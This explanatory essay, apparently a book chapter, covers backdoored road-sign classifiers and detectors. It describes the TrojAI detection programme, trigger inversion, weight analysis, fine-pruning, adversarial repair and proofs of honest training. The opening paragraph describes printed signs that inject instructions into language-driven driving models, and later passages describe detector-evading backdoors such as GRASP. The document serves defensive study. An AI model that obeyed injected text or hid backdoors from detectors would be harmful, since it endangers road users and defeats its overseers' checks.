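Some newer driving models interpret a whole scene in words and can take the text on a sign as an instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for printed messages that would make such models choose a dangerous action. Their signs succeeded 81.8 percent of the time against DriveLM, a research driving system, and in at least 87 percent of trials with a real robotic vehicle in their most successful setting. In one scene, DriveLM ignored a sign saying "Proceed" and stopped for pedestrians, but it went ahead when the researchers changed the sign's colours. In another, described in The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, the words "Turn left" made it choose to turn although people were crossing. The model could override safety concerns even when it still recognised the pedestrians. The attack isn't a backdoor,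 because it needs no dishonest trainer, but it weakens the redundancy argument for this kind of system. Detecting people in the road protects them only if the model gives them more weight than the sign when it chooses an action.

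## The TrojAI programme's search for triggers in sign classifiers

The stop sign with a yellow square became the public example for TrojAI, a US government research programme. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The name comes from "Trojan", IARPA's word for a backdoor. The programme's early web page, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)*, repeats the 2017 scenario, with a sticky note as the yellow square. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) uses the same example.

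Both versions say that "just a few additional examples" of marked stop signs are enough, but Gu and colleagues marked every stop sign in their training set.

Intelligence agencies, like the users of a sign detector, receive finished networks and can't see how somebody else trained them. IARPA therefore paid four groups, led by ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International, to build programs that inspect a finished network and estimate how likely it is to contain a backdoor. Cars were never the agency's main interest, and the programme's current page, IARPA's *TrojAI*, has replaced the stop sign example with a classifier that mistakes anyone with a military patch for a civilian.

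### Thousands of networks with a known answer

Testing such programs requires networks whose training history is known. NIST and its partners trained 19,264 of them over the programme, about half with a backdoor, according to the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The first four rounds covered traffic signs, and later rounds covered language models, malware detectors and game-playing agents.

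For these rounds, the test team made artificial images by placing an invented traffic sign over a street photograph. Most of the poisoning triggers were either a coloured polygon, on the sign or in the background, or a colour filter over the whole image, such as a sepia tone. The early networks were fairly small, and the team trained each one from a different random starting point, so even two networks without backdoors had very different weights.

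Many of the triggers worked on only one class of sign, as in the 2017 attack that made a network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. Unlike Gu and colleagues, the test team also put the trigger on other signs and kept their correct labels, so the network had to learn to respond to it only on the chosen class. Some triggers worked only in a particular colour or position.

NIST published one part of each collection with the answers, so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the other two parts secret. Teams could submit a program roughly every 12 hours, and NIST ran it on the hidden test networks, on machines without internet access. NIST used a separate holdout set to check whether a team had just tuned its program to the test set by submitting repeatedly. The secrecy also kept people from inspecting the networks by hand, which mattered because IARPA wanted an automatic tool.

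Of the trigger-inversion entries in the final report, Purdue University's had the lowest cross-entropy. The table gives their results and the size of each sign round.

| Round | Training networks | Test | Holdout | Total | Cross-entropy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,200 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| 2, August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 144 | 1,392 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| 3, December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 288 | 1,584 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
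| 4, February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 288 | 1,583 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

The 1,104 networks on NIST's own page for the August 2020 collection are evidently only the published part.

### A score that punishes confident mistakes

For each network, a detector returns a probability $p$ that it contains a backdoor. Let $y$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The first rounds ranked detectors by cross-entropy, averaged over $N$ networks:

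$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right].$$

A lower score is better. Suppose a detector examines four networks, two of them backdoored, and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 each time. Each answer scores $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$, so the average is also 0.105. If the detector instead gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 for one network, that answer scores $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.303$, and the average rises to 0.655. This is barely better than answering 0.5 every time, which scores 0.693, even though the detector got three out of four right. If it had used 0.75 instead of 0.9, the same three correct answers and one mistake would have scored 0.562.

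The programme set its early target at 0.345, half the score a detector would get by guessing. A detector scores about 0.345 if it is right about 89 percent of the time and reports that level of confidence in its answers. Purdue's entries met the target in all four rounds.

In the August 2020 round, an entry from Indiana University scored 6.19, nine times worse than guessing. That score doesn't make a detector useless, since one that got only three networks in ten wrong would score about 6.2 if it gave the correct answer a one-in-a-billion chance each time it erred. Teams soon learned to avoid such penalties by limiting how close their probabilities could get to 0 or 1, and they spent much of their effort adjusting probabilities instead of finding backdoors.

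The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, which avoids this problem. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Indiana entry had a ROC-AUC of 0.71. But ROC-AUC doesn't provide a cutoff score for rejecting a network, and a user with only one network has no others to rank it against.

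### Weight analysis

One way to search for a backdoor is to examine only a network's weights, without showing it any images. ICSI's version computes simple statistics for each layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread, and measures of how the weights vary together. It does this for many networks already known to be clean or backdoored, and an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, then learns which combinations of statistics distinguish the two groups. To check a new network, the program computes the same statistics and passes them to the classifier.

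A variant from UC San Diego is easier to follow because it uses only the final layer. In that layer, each label has its own row of weights, which determines how strongly each feature counts toward the label. If a trigger sends every kind of sign to "speed limit", the row for "speed limit" has to accept a much wider range of features than the others, so its weights tend to add up to more. Suppose the row totals for five labels are 4.1, 4.3, 4.5, 4.6 and 7.9. Dixon's Q test, a standard check for a single outlier, divides the gap next to the suspicious value by the whole range:

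$$Q = \frac{7.9-4.6}{7.9-4.1} \approx 0.87.$$

With five values, a result above about 0.71 is unusual at the 95 percent level, so the program would flag the network. The method's developers claim this signature only for triggers that work on every class. A trigger that works only on stop signs needs a much smaller change and would probably leave a weaker trace.

Neuron order also makes networks hard to compare. Two neurons in the same layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing how the network behaves, so the 500th weight in one network has no particular relation to the 500th weight in another. Reese and colleagues tested detectors on 250 networks that classified German traffic signs, half of them backdoored and all trained from random starting points. A detector that compared weights position by position had a ROC-AUC of 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. When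 the researchers sorted the weights in each layer by size before comparing them, the ROC-AUC rose to 0.90.

The sorting helped because those networks had no common origin. In TrojAI's sign round of September 2022, the same researchers reached 0.99 without sorting, and sorting made the results worse. They note that networks in the later rounds typically started from publicly available ones. Each weight's position then keeps its meaning, so a detector can subtract the original weights to find what training changed. To allow this comparison, a user who hires a trainer could require him to start from a public network that she also has. She would still need other clean and backdoored networks from the same starting point to learn which changes are suspicious.

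Weight analysis becomes less accurate as networks grow, as ICSI found when it kept the data and the type of trigger fixed. Training can spread a backdoor over thousands of tiny changes to a large network's many spare weights, but it has to make larger changes in a small network. ICSI cautions that a larger network also yields more statistics, so the classifier that detects backdoors needs more example networks to learn from. Some of the decline may therefore come from too few examples rather than better-hidden backdoors. This makes little difference to the user, who is unlikely to have many examples either.

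### Trigger inversion

The other main approach tries to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, an influential early method, does this for each label in turn and compares the results. It assumes that making a clean network classify all sorts of signs as "speed limit" takes a large change to the image, while a backdoored network needs only a small patch.

The search starts with clean images $x_i$, a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The altered image is

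$$x_i' = (1-m)\,x_i + m\,\Delta.$$

For a target label $t$, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x_i'),\,t) + \lambda \sum_{\text{pixels}} m.$$

The first term is small when the network gives the altered images the label $t$, the second is small when the patch is small, and $\lambda$ balances the two. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the image. The program repeats the search for every label, then checks whether one label needs an unusually small patch.

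In an invented example, the patches for five sign labels measure 60, 75, 80, 95 and 12 pixels, and the 12-pixel patch is for "speed limit". The median size is 75. The distances from it are 15, 0, 5, 20 and 63, and their median is 15. Multiplying 15 by 1.48 gives about 22 pixels, a measure of spread comparable to a standard deviation. The "speed limit" patch is 63 pixels below the median size, or 2.8 times that spread, and a common rule treats anything above 2 as an outlier. The program would therefore report a probable backdoor, with "speed limit" as its target label, and a patch that activates it.

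That patch is the main advantage over weight analysis, which produces only a probability. The user can paste it onto her own clean images and watch the labels change, then try it on a network from another supplier. If it changes only the delivered network's labels, she has concrete evidence to show the trainer. The patch doesn't have to look like the real trigger, since a few pixels in the right colours may be enough.

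The simple search has trouble with the 2017 stop-sign attack, because a patch that works only on stop signs won't make the classifier read warning signs as speed limit signs. The program has to search each pair of source and target labels separately, which for 20 labels means 380 searches instead of 20. Purdue's K-Arm searches every label briefly, then spends most of its time on those whose patches are small or shrinking quickly. It cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with older methods that search every label fully.

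Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially for larger networks, but it wasn't the most successful in every sign round. In September 2022, SRI's trigger inversion had a ROC-AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.99 for weight analysis. Trigger inversion may also depend on example networks more than the description suggests. SRI's TopoTrigger reconstructs several candidate triggers and passes their shape, colour and success rate to a classifier trained on known networks. Its accuracy grew by about 10 percent for every tenfold increase in known networks.

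### Triggers that nobody planted

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A small patch can also change the labels that a network with no backdoor assigns, because the network learned a poor rule. Reese and colleagues call these cases "natural Trojans" and give the example of a network that always associates cows with grass. Much the same thing happened with road signs when a Tesla tested by McAfee read a taped 35 speed-limit sign as 85.

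Purdue's Ex-Ray is designed to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones by examining what they change inside the network. Suppose trigger inversion finds a patch that makes the network classify 30 signs as 80 signs. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest group of neurons that distinguishes clean images of the two signs. Copying those neurons' activity from the 80 signs to the 30 signs should make the network classify the 30 signs as 80, and copying in the other direction should do the reverse. Ex-Ray then repeats the comparison between clean 30 signs and 30 signs with the patch. If the two groups of neurons largely overlap, the patch mostly imitates the real difference between a 3 and an 8, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. If they don't, the patch changes the label in some other way, as a yellow square would.

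This improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25 percent and that of another scanner, ABS, by 17 to 41 percent. The gains suggest that natural triggers accounted for many of the earlier mistakes. The August 2020 round was especially prone to them because its networks had not been hardened against adversarial examples.

A dishonest trainer could try to exploit such a filter by choosing a trigger that resembles part of the target sign, such as a short black stroke on a 3. Ex-Ray might then classify it as natural. For safety, a carmaker has little reason to care whether a trigger is natural or planted, since a network that reads 30 as 80 because of a small sticker is unfit for a car either way. The distinction matters more when the carmaker wants to hold the trainer responsible.

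### Good results that didn't carry over

NIST took detectors submitted to rounds 2, 3 and 4 and ran each on the other two rounds. All three rounds used artificial signs, so this was a modest test of whether a detector generalised. One team's round 3 detector did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. No round 3 detector from the team that included Purdue worked well on round 4. Some of that team's round 4 detectors did well on rounds 2 and 4 and reasonably on round 3, but the team had by then seen networks from all three rounds, so this is weaker evidence that the detectors would work on unfamiliar networks.

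The same team's early round 4 entries did very well on the published networks but poorly on the hidden ones. Its next entry did worse on the published networks but better on the hidden ones, and met the target. The teams NIST examined did not do much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so they had apparently not tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

Combining detectors didn't reliably solve the problem. Cross-entropy changed by 13 percent on average between the test and holdout sets for the best single detectors, compared with 60 percent for one type of combination. Detectors submitted to the same round also tended to agree, with average correlations above 0.6, so adding another often provided little new information.

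NIST also examined which networks were hardest to judge. In the September 2022 sign round, it chose 96 detectors from six teams that had performed well overall. They correctly judged 87 percent of the networks with more than 15 sign classes but only 76 percent of those with fewer. This is understandable for methods that look for an outlier among the labels, because an outlier is hard to recognise among a handful of values. The 2017 sign detector had only three classes.

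The type of trigger mattered even more. Detection accuracy was more than 20 percent lower for backdoored networks without a colour-filter trigger. A small patch is therefore harder to detect than a filter over the whole image, which is a problem for users worried about stickers. Architecture had little effect on average but a large one for some teams. One team's detectors correctly classified 95 percent of ResNet-50 networks but 67 percent of those using MobileNet, a smaller design.

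Other patterns were less consistent. Backdoored networks with low accuracy were harder to identify in February 2021, but those with high accuracy were harder to identify in September 2022. The final report contradicts itself on whether a trigger is harder to detect when it appears in many training images or in few. The answer matters because a dishonest trainer chooses how many images to mark.

NIST had too few networks to settle such questions. In the February 2021 round, it estimated that the settings it could control allowed about 900 million different networks, of which it had analysed roughly 300.

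### From classifying a sign to finding it

The sign rounds used classifiers, but a car needs a detector, which also finds the sign in the image. TrojAI held detector rounds in August 2022 and February 2023, using both artificial scenes and real photographs. The triggers could still change an object's label, but they could also make the detector miss an object, report one that wasn't there or shift the box around an object.

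Trigger inversion takes far more computation on a detector than on a classifier, because a detector considers many boxes in each image and a trigger could affect any of them. In the August 2022 round, the teams had ten minutes per network. Neural Cleanse, ABS and similar scanners would have needed 50 hours on average, or 300 times the limit. In 2025, Georgia Tech researchers working on an attack called VillainNet reported that checking takes even more computation for driving networks that adapt themselves on the road.

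Purdue's scanner, ODSCAN, first selects a few pairs of classes that seem most likely to be involved in an attack. It pastes a trial patch near objects of one class and adjusts the patch to push the detector's predictions for all nearby boxes toward the other class. After a few steps, it continues with only the boxes that respond most. The scan takes a few hundred seconds. On 594 detectors from the two rounds, its accuracy was about 94 percent, compared with 61 percent for older scanners adapted to the task.

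In the harder February 2023 round, ODSCAN scored a ROC-AUC of 0.93, far ahead of every other team. ICSI's weight analysis fell to 0.75, and the linear method that had scored 0.99 on sign classifiers fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Success on classifiers is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on the network in a car.

ODSCAN also benefits from searching only for polygonal patches, because the test team's patch triggers were polygons. The restriction helps to exclude other patterns that happen to fool a detector without a backdoor. A Post-it note would fit the restriction, but a flower sticker may not.

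### A user with one network

A TrojAI team knew that about half of the networks were backdoored. A user has one network and no such figure, which changes the meaning of the detector's answer. Suppose a well-calibrated detector reports 90 percent in the competition. The evidence then favours a backdoor by nine to one, since the odds were even before the test. If the user believes that one delivered network in 100 is backdoored, her odds become

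$$\frac{1}{99} \times 9 = \frac{1}{11},$$

or a probability of about 8 percent. If she thinks it is one in 1,000, the result is just under 1 percent. Most alarms would then be false, even with a detector as good as the best ones in the sign rounds. A low score is more useful. If the detector reports 10 percent, her estimate falls from one in 100 to about one in 900.

Nobody knows the right starting figure, and it surely depends on who trained the network. A second method would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Another nine-to-one result would then raise the 8 percent to 45 percent, but detectors often give the same results, so the true increase would probably be smaller. Inspecting a reconstructed patch is likely to be more informative than a third or fourth score.

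The user also lacks the roughly 1,000 labelled networks that teams had in the early rounds. The organisers came to see providing that many as unrealistic and published fewer in later rounds, sometimes only one clean network and one backdoored one. She could train her own collection, but she hired the trainer because training even one network was too much work. A specialist laboratory could train a collection for many users at once, provided their networks had similar architectures.

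The competition used artificial signs, and if these were easier to tell apart than real ones, it understated the number of false alarms on real signs. Real speed-limit signs may differ by a single digit, so natural triggers between them could be common. The sign rounds also did not use printed stickers filmed from a moving car. This matters less for finding a backdoor, because both methods work on the network itself, but a reconstructed patch that works on digital images might fail on the road, leaving the user unsure how dangerous the backdoor is.

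The most serious difference is that the test team wasn't trying to defeat any particular detector. It built its image backdoors by ordinary poisoning and published examples with the answers. A dishonest trainer controls the whole training process and can run the published detectors himself, changing the network until they no longer flag it. Researchers in the programme showed that this is feasible with their GRASP method, which alters a backdoor so that trigger inversion, a search guided by gradients, fails to find it while the trigger still works. A clean result therefore does much more to rule out a backdoor from a careless attacker than one from an attacker who prepared for the test.

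If the user finds a backdoor, the safest choice is to reject the network. Repairing it may be cheaper, but Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem.

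## Repairing a delivered model by pruning and retraining

A user who can't tell whether a network contains a backdoor can repair it as if it did. If the repair hardly harms a backdoor-free network, she doesn't need to know which kind she received. Fine-pruning, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2018, is an early example of such a repair, and later studies still use it as a baseline.

Pruning relies on the trigger neurons that the 2017 team found in the sign detector. In networks like this one, a neuron outputs zero unless its weighted input is positive. Training strengthens the response of a trigger neuron to a yellow square, but not to anything else, so the neuron appears inactive on clean images.

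The user runs clean images through the network and records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. She removes the neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measures accuracy after each removal. She stops when accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount, which was 4 percent in the 2018 tests. Then she briefly retrains the remaining network on clean images.

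Pruning goes through roughly three phases. It first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor marked images, so nothing changes. It then removes the trigger neurons, and the attack stops working while clean accuracy holds. Finally, it removes neurons that the network needs for ordinary signs. The user sees only the clean accuracy, so she can't tell when the second phase begins, but if she continues until accuracy drops, she has probably passed through it. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues pruned, the attack collapsed after they removed 68 to 82 percent of the layer's neurons.

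Retraining alone would not change the weights of idle neurons, which is also why the backdoor survived when the model was adapted to Swedish signs. Pruning removes these neurons first, and retraining then recovers lost accuracy and changes the remaining neurons.

### What it did to the sign detector

Liu and colleagues tried the treatment on a sign detector, a face recogniser and a program that recognises spoken digits. All figures are percentages.

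| | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after fine-pruning | Attack success before | After retraining only | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 84.9 | 87.3 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Faces | 97.8 | 97.8 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits | 99.0 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |

The face result doesn't fit the explanation very well. If the trigger neurons had been completely idle on clean faces, retraining alone should have left the backdoor in place, but retraining removed it entirely. Some of those neurons probably also responded a little to ordinary faces.

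Road signs did much worse than the other two, though part of the gap comes from the way the study measures success. The face and speech attacks were targeted, so a wrong answer counted only if it was the attacker's. The sign attack was the random-target one, where any wrong reading counts, including one that the sticker causes by covering part of the sign. Applying the same formula to the honest detector of 2017, which read 90.0 percent of clean signs and 82.0 percent of marked ones correctly, gives

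$$1 - \frac{82.0}{90.0} \approx 0.09.$$

A detector with no backdoor can thus have an "attack success" of 9 percent. If the two detectors are comparable, around a third of the 28.8 percent may be unrelated to the backdoor. Liu and colleagues did not apply the repair to the targeted stop-sign network, so their results don't establish how often a repaired detector would still classify a marked stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

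An attacker who expects fine-pruning keeps somewhat more of his success, 37 percent instead of 29.

### One marked sign and a hundred cars

After the repair, the detector reads 87.3 percent of clean signs correctly. An attack success of 28.8 percent means that on marked signs the figure is

$$0.873 \times (1 - 0.288) \approx 0.62.$$

Suppose a hundred cars with this detector pass a sign with the sticker on it, and each car relies on a single image. On average, 38 would fail to read the sign correctly. About 13 would have failed without the sticker, so the sticker accounts for the other 25. If the cars failed independently, the number of failures would nearly always be between 28 and 48.

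But the 2018 figure is an average over many different test images, and identical copies of a network give identical answers to the same image. The cars differ only in where the camera is, how the light falls and how dirty the lens is. Write $p$ for the average failure rate, $n$ for the number of cars and $\rho$ for the correlation between the failures of any two cars. The standard deviation of the number of failures is then

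$$\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]}.$$

For $p = 0.38$ and $n = 100$, this gives about 5 cars if $\rho = 0$ and about 43 if $\rho = 0.8$. In the second case, usually either nearly all the cars read the sign correctly or nearly all fail. The average over many signs is still 38, but a carmaker that watched a hundred cars pass one marked sign safely would have learned little about the next sign. An attacker can also choose which sign to mark instead of picking one at random.

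The true value of $\rho$ is unknown. It is probably high for cars that pass within the same hour and lower when one car passes at noon and another at dusk.

### Fine-pruning on newer sign networks

Fine-pruning has done badly in later tests on road signs. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers with six kinds of backdoor on small pictures of German signs, then compared nine repair methods, each of which could use 5 percent of the training images. The table shows four of these methods. "Patch trigger" is the BadNets attack, and the last two columns are averages over all six attacks, in percent.

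| | Attack success, patch trigger | Attack success, average | Clean accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 100 | 99.0 | 94.2 |
| Fine-pruning | 100 | 65.4 | 94.8 |
| FT-SAM (refined retraining) | 100 | 34.1 | 94.6 |
| SAU (adversarial retraining) | 0 | 0.1 | 92.9 |
| Iwahana and colleagues' method | 6.8 | 2.4 | 93.9 |

Fine-pruning had no effect on the type of trigger it was designed for. FT-SAM also failed against that trigger here, although it cut the same attack's success rate to 2.8 percent on a standard collection of animal and vehicle photographs. Even plain retraining gives different results in different laboratories. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports that it cleared the backdoor from 11 of 11 networks in one set-up and 1 of 8 in another, with the same kind of attack on the same photographs. The set-ups differed in architecture, in the share of poisoned images and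 in other details. A user can't assume that a method that worked in a published test will work on her own network, and without the trigger she can't measure whether it did.

The more successful methods first look for something that behaves like the trigger. Adversarial retraining searches for small changes $\delta$ to clean images that make the network fail, then adjusts the weights so that it gives the right labels anyway:

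$$\min_\Theta \; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \; \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x_i+\delta),\, z_i).$$

In a backdoored network, the easiest changes that cause a mistake often use the same pathway as the trigger, so training the network to resist them also weakens that pathway. Iwahana and colleagues look for such changes inside the network, in the layer just before the labels. For each label, they compute the smallest shift in that layer's activity that would make the network assign that label to every clean image. A backdoor makes one label easy to reach, so the shift for that label is unusually small. They then retrain the network to give correct labels even when that shift is added.

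Their rule for German signs flags a label if its shift is at least two standard deviations below the average. In the network with the patch trigger, the attacker's label was 2.77 standard deviations below the average and the next label was 1.40 below. The rule works with 43 kinds of sign but could not work with the three classes of the 2017 detector, because none of $n$ values can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from their mean, and for three values that limit is 1.41. The user would have to lower the threshold, and the rule would then also flag labels in networks without a backdoor.

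All the backdoors in this comparison sent every kind of sign to one label. The method might miss a trigger that works only on stop signs, for the same reason that the simplest trigger inversion does.

### Repairing a detector

Repairs designed for classifiers work less well on detectors. A detector makes many predictions for each frame, most of them about background, so a correction meant for one sign is easily diluted. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) adapts adversarial retraining to this problem. The method picks one sign in a clean image and searches for a small change inside the sign's bounding box that makes the detector mislabel or miss it. During retraining, an extra loss term, applied only to predictions about that sign, pushes the true label's score above the detector's reporting threshold and the scores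 of other labels below it.

The team tested this on three detector designs trained on road-sign photographs, using 100 clean images for the repair. The table gives medians in percent. The first two columns cover attacks that change a sign's label or hide the sign, except that the share of marked signs still read correctly covers only the label-changing attacks. The last column compares the usual accuracy score for detectors after the repair with the score before it.

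| | Attack success left | Marked signs read correctly | Clean performance, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 74.7 | 34.8 | 106.6 |
| FT-SAM, best older method | 65.3 | 42.7 | 93.1 |
| New method, most thorough version | 3.7 | 86.1 | 90.5 |
| New method, simpler version | 7.2 | 91.6 | 99.4 |

The thorough version searches separately for changes that mislabel the sign and changes that hide it, and favours whichever is easier to achieve. The simpler version looks for whatever raises the detector's classification loss most. Dunnett and colleagues recommend the thorough version because the user doesn't know which kind of attack to expect, and they judge it the most reliable against both. On road signs, however, the simpler version seems the better choice. It leaves slightly more of the attack in place but reduces clean performance by less than 1 percent, compared with almost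 10 percent for the thorough version. It also works better against attacks that hide the sign, leaving 10 percent of the attack's success instead of 25 percent.

Pruning had quite different effects here than in 2018. Attack success fell below half only after the researchers had removed more than 50 to 70 percent of the neurons, depending on the detector. The attack failed at that point because the whole detector was failing. It had become much worse on clean images, and it read no more of the marked signs correctly than before.

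With only 25 clean images, the thorough version still cut attack success to 10.8 percent. The results largely held on photographs of real signs with paper triggers, though the share of signs read correctly varied more. The computing time is modest, since a single pass over 100 images would take less than a minute and a half on one high-end processor, even with the slowest of the three designs.

None of the three was Faster R-CNN, the 2017 detector. Dunnett and colleagues know of one earlier repair method for detectors. It is made for Faster R-CNN, but it needs examples of the trigger, which the user doesn't have. Their test attacks affected signs of every class, so their repair method is also untested against a trigger that works only on stop signs.

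### The price for an honest network

If most trainers are honest, most of the networks that a cautious user prunes and retrains will have no backdoor. The main drawback of the repair is then its effect on clean networks. Studies of repair seldom measure this effect and instead report how much accuracy a backdoored network loses.

To measure how much accuracy is lost in a repair, Xu and colleagues paired each backdoored network with a control network, trained the same way but with practically no poisoned images, and treated both. In their main comparison, seven of eight treatments lowered the control network's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined most of the control networks. The amount of clean data made a large difference. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the user had 1 percent of the training images and by 0.28 points when she had all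 of them. The experiments used small photographs of everyday objects, so the figures for road signs could differ. Still, the result is encouraging for a user who supplied the training data herself, because she has all of it.

The twins also help to explain why accuracy sometimes rises after a repair, as it did for the 2018 sign detector. Training programs usually shrink their step size toward the end so that the weights can settle. Xu and colleagues found that some widely used test networks had been trained without this stage. When they treated honest networks trained the same way, accuracy rose by an average of 1.84 points across three treatments, including fine-pruning, because the repair was partly finishing the original training. The same treatments lowered accuracy by an average of 0.78 points in honest networks trained with the normal schedule.

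Something similar may have raised the sign detector from 84.9 to 87.3 percent, since learning the random-target attack had lowered the 2017 network's clean accuracy by several points. Such a rise doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. Fine-pruning also improved the clean performance of Dunnett and colleagues' detectors but left three quarters of the attack in place.

### Repair without detection

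Reese and colleagues warn that part of a backdoor may survive a repair, so the user might want to scan the repaired network again. Even a clean scan can't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient test can find every backdoor a trainer could plant. Their result doesn't make an ordinary poisoned sign detector hard to catch.

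One approach is to remove backdoors without looking for them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their introductory example is a program that gets 15 percent of sums wrong. Suppose the user wants 7 + 5, working modulo 100, and suspects that the program gets this sum wrong. She picks a random number, say 30, asks for 7 + 30 and 5 − 30, and gets 37 and 75. She then asks for 37 + 75 and gets 12, without ever having asked the program for 7 + 5. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time, so if she repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of error becomes very small.

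The method works because addition follows a known rule that connects the answer to one question with the answers to others. The proofs cover functions with similar structure, such as linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. Nobody knows a comparable rule for working out the label of one stop-sign photograph from the labels of random other photographs. A repair of this kind is also only worthwhile if it takes fewer resources than learning the task from scratch.

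A more practical related method adds random noise to several copies of the image and takes a vote over the network's outputs, but Goldwasser and colleagues explain why it fails against a dishonest trainer. It works only if most images close to the original get the right label, and the trainer can make the network mislabel all of them. A yellow-square trigger, for example, is still recognizable after some noise is added.

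### Proof that training was honest

The other defense is to check the training instead of the network. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the trainer proves cryptographically that an agreed program produced the delivered weights from agreed data, without revealing anything that must stay private. If the user supplied the data, the trainer could no longer add stop signs marked with the trigger or set the weights by hand.

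Goldwasser and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that such a proof must also cover the random numbers that training starts from, since a trainer who chooses them could use them to hide a backdoor. The user can supply these numbers, or the user and trainer can generate them together. The proof helps only when the user is buying nothing but computing power. A trainer who also provides the data or designs the training can build a backdoor into either one and still prove that he ran the training as specified.

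The main obstacle is still the time needed to prove the training. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives figures for two systems. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, VeriML took 16.7 seconds to prove a computation that runs in 1.5 seconds, eleven times as long. Checking the proof took 1.2 seconds, nearly as long as the computation itself. A faster system, zkDL, uses graphics processors and proves each training step in under a second for a network with 10 million weights and 64 examples per step. At that rate, a hundred passes over the 8,612 photographs of the 2017 experiment, about 13,500 steps, would take less than four hours. A real sign detector would take far longer, because the work in the convolutional layers grows with the number of pixels, and a camera frame of 1000 by 600 pixels has more than 700 times as many as a digit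 image.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers much larger models than earlier work, namely language models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. A sign detector would be at the lower end of that range or below it. However, the paper's efficiency figures are estimates, made by timing the separate operations on artificial data and adding up the times for each model, rather than by measuring a complete training run.

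Replaying part of the training is a simpler check. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the order of the images and the random numbers, and the user repeats a few stretches and checks whether she gets the same weights. If the trainer poisoned the data throughout, as the 2017 team did, replaying a single stretch would probably reveal it. If he cheated in only 10 of 1,000 stretches, replaying 20 at random would catch him about 18 percent of the time. To catch him 95 percent of the time, she would have to repeat about a quarter of the training. Different processors also round numbers slightly differently, so she has to accept small mismatches, and a careful cheat could try to stay within that margin.

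### Why outsource, then?

Every method in this section requires the user to do some of the work she paid the trainer to do. A user who has the data, processors and staff to repair a network may not have needed to hire a trainer.

Whether repair makes sense depends on what the user was buying from the training service. If she was buying computing power, it still does, because she could easily have enough to retrain a model but not to train one from scratch. Liu and colleagues retrained AlexNet, the network behind the spoken-digit test, within an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days.

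The objection is much stronger for expertise. Fine-pruning requires the user to choose how far to prune, and the newer methods have more settings. Iwahana and colleagues gave their correction term a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 2.0, depending on the image collection. A researcher who planted the trigger can measure which value works. The user could practice on a network she had backdoored herself, but that takes the skills she lacked, and success against her own trigger wouldn't guarantee success against the trainer's.

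A large carmaker can spread the cost of one network over every car it sells, and a sign detector is small by current standards. If the carmaker owns enough labelled photographs, training from scratch may cost little more than a careful repair, and none of the weights would come from the outside trainer. As a middle course, Liu and colleagues describe adding random noise to the delivered weights before retraining. Enough noise removes any backdoor because it erases everything the network learned, so the user is in effect training a new one. They leave open how much noise is enough.

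She could also pay a second firm to do the repair, but that firm could plant a backdoor of its own.

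## Who trains a vehicle's sign reader and who answers for it

How easily an outsider can plant a backdoor depends on how much of the work a company outsources. A company that lacks computers can rent them and run its own training program. One that lacks staff can pay a service to run the training, or buy a camera that already reads signs. Even a company that does all its own training may send its photographs out for labelling. Of these arrangements, the 2017 threat model closely fits only the training service.

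| | What the outsider controls | What the user can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computers | The machines that run the user's program | Program, data, settings and weights |
| Training service | The training program, its settings and the weights | The weights, and any data she supplied |
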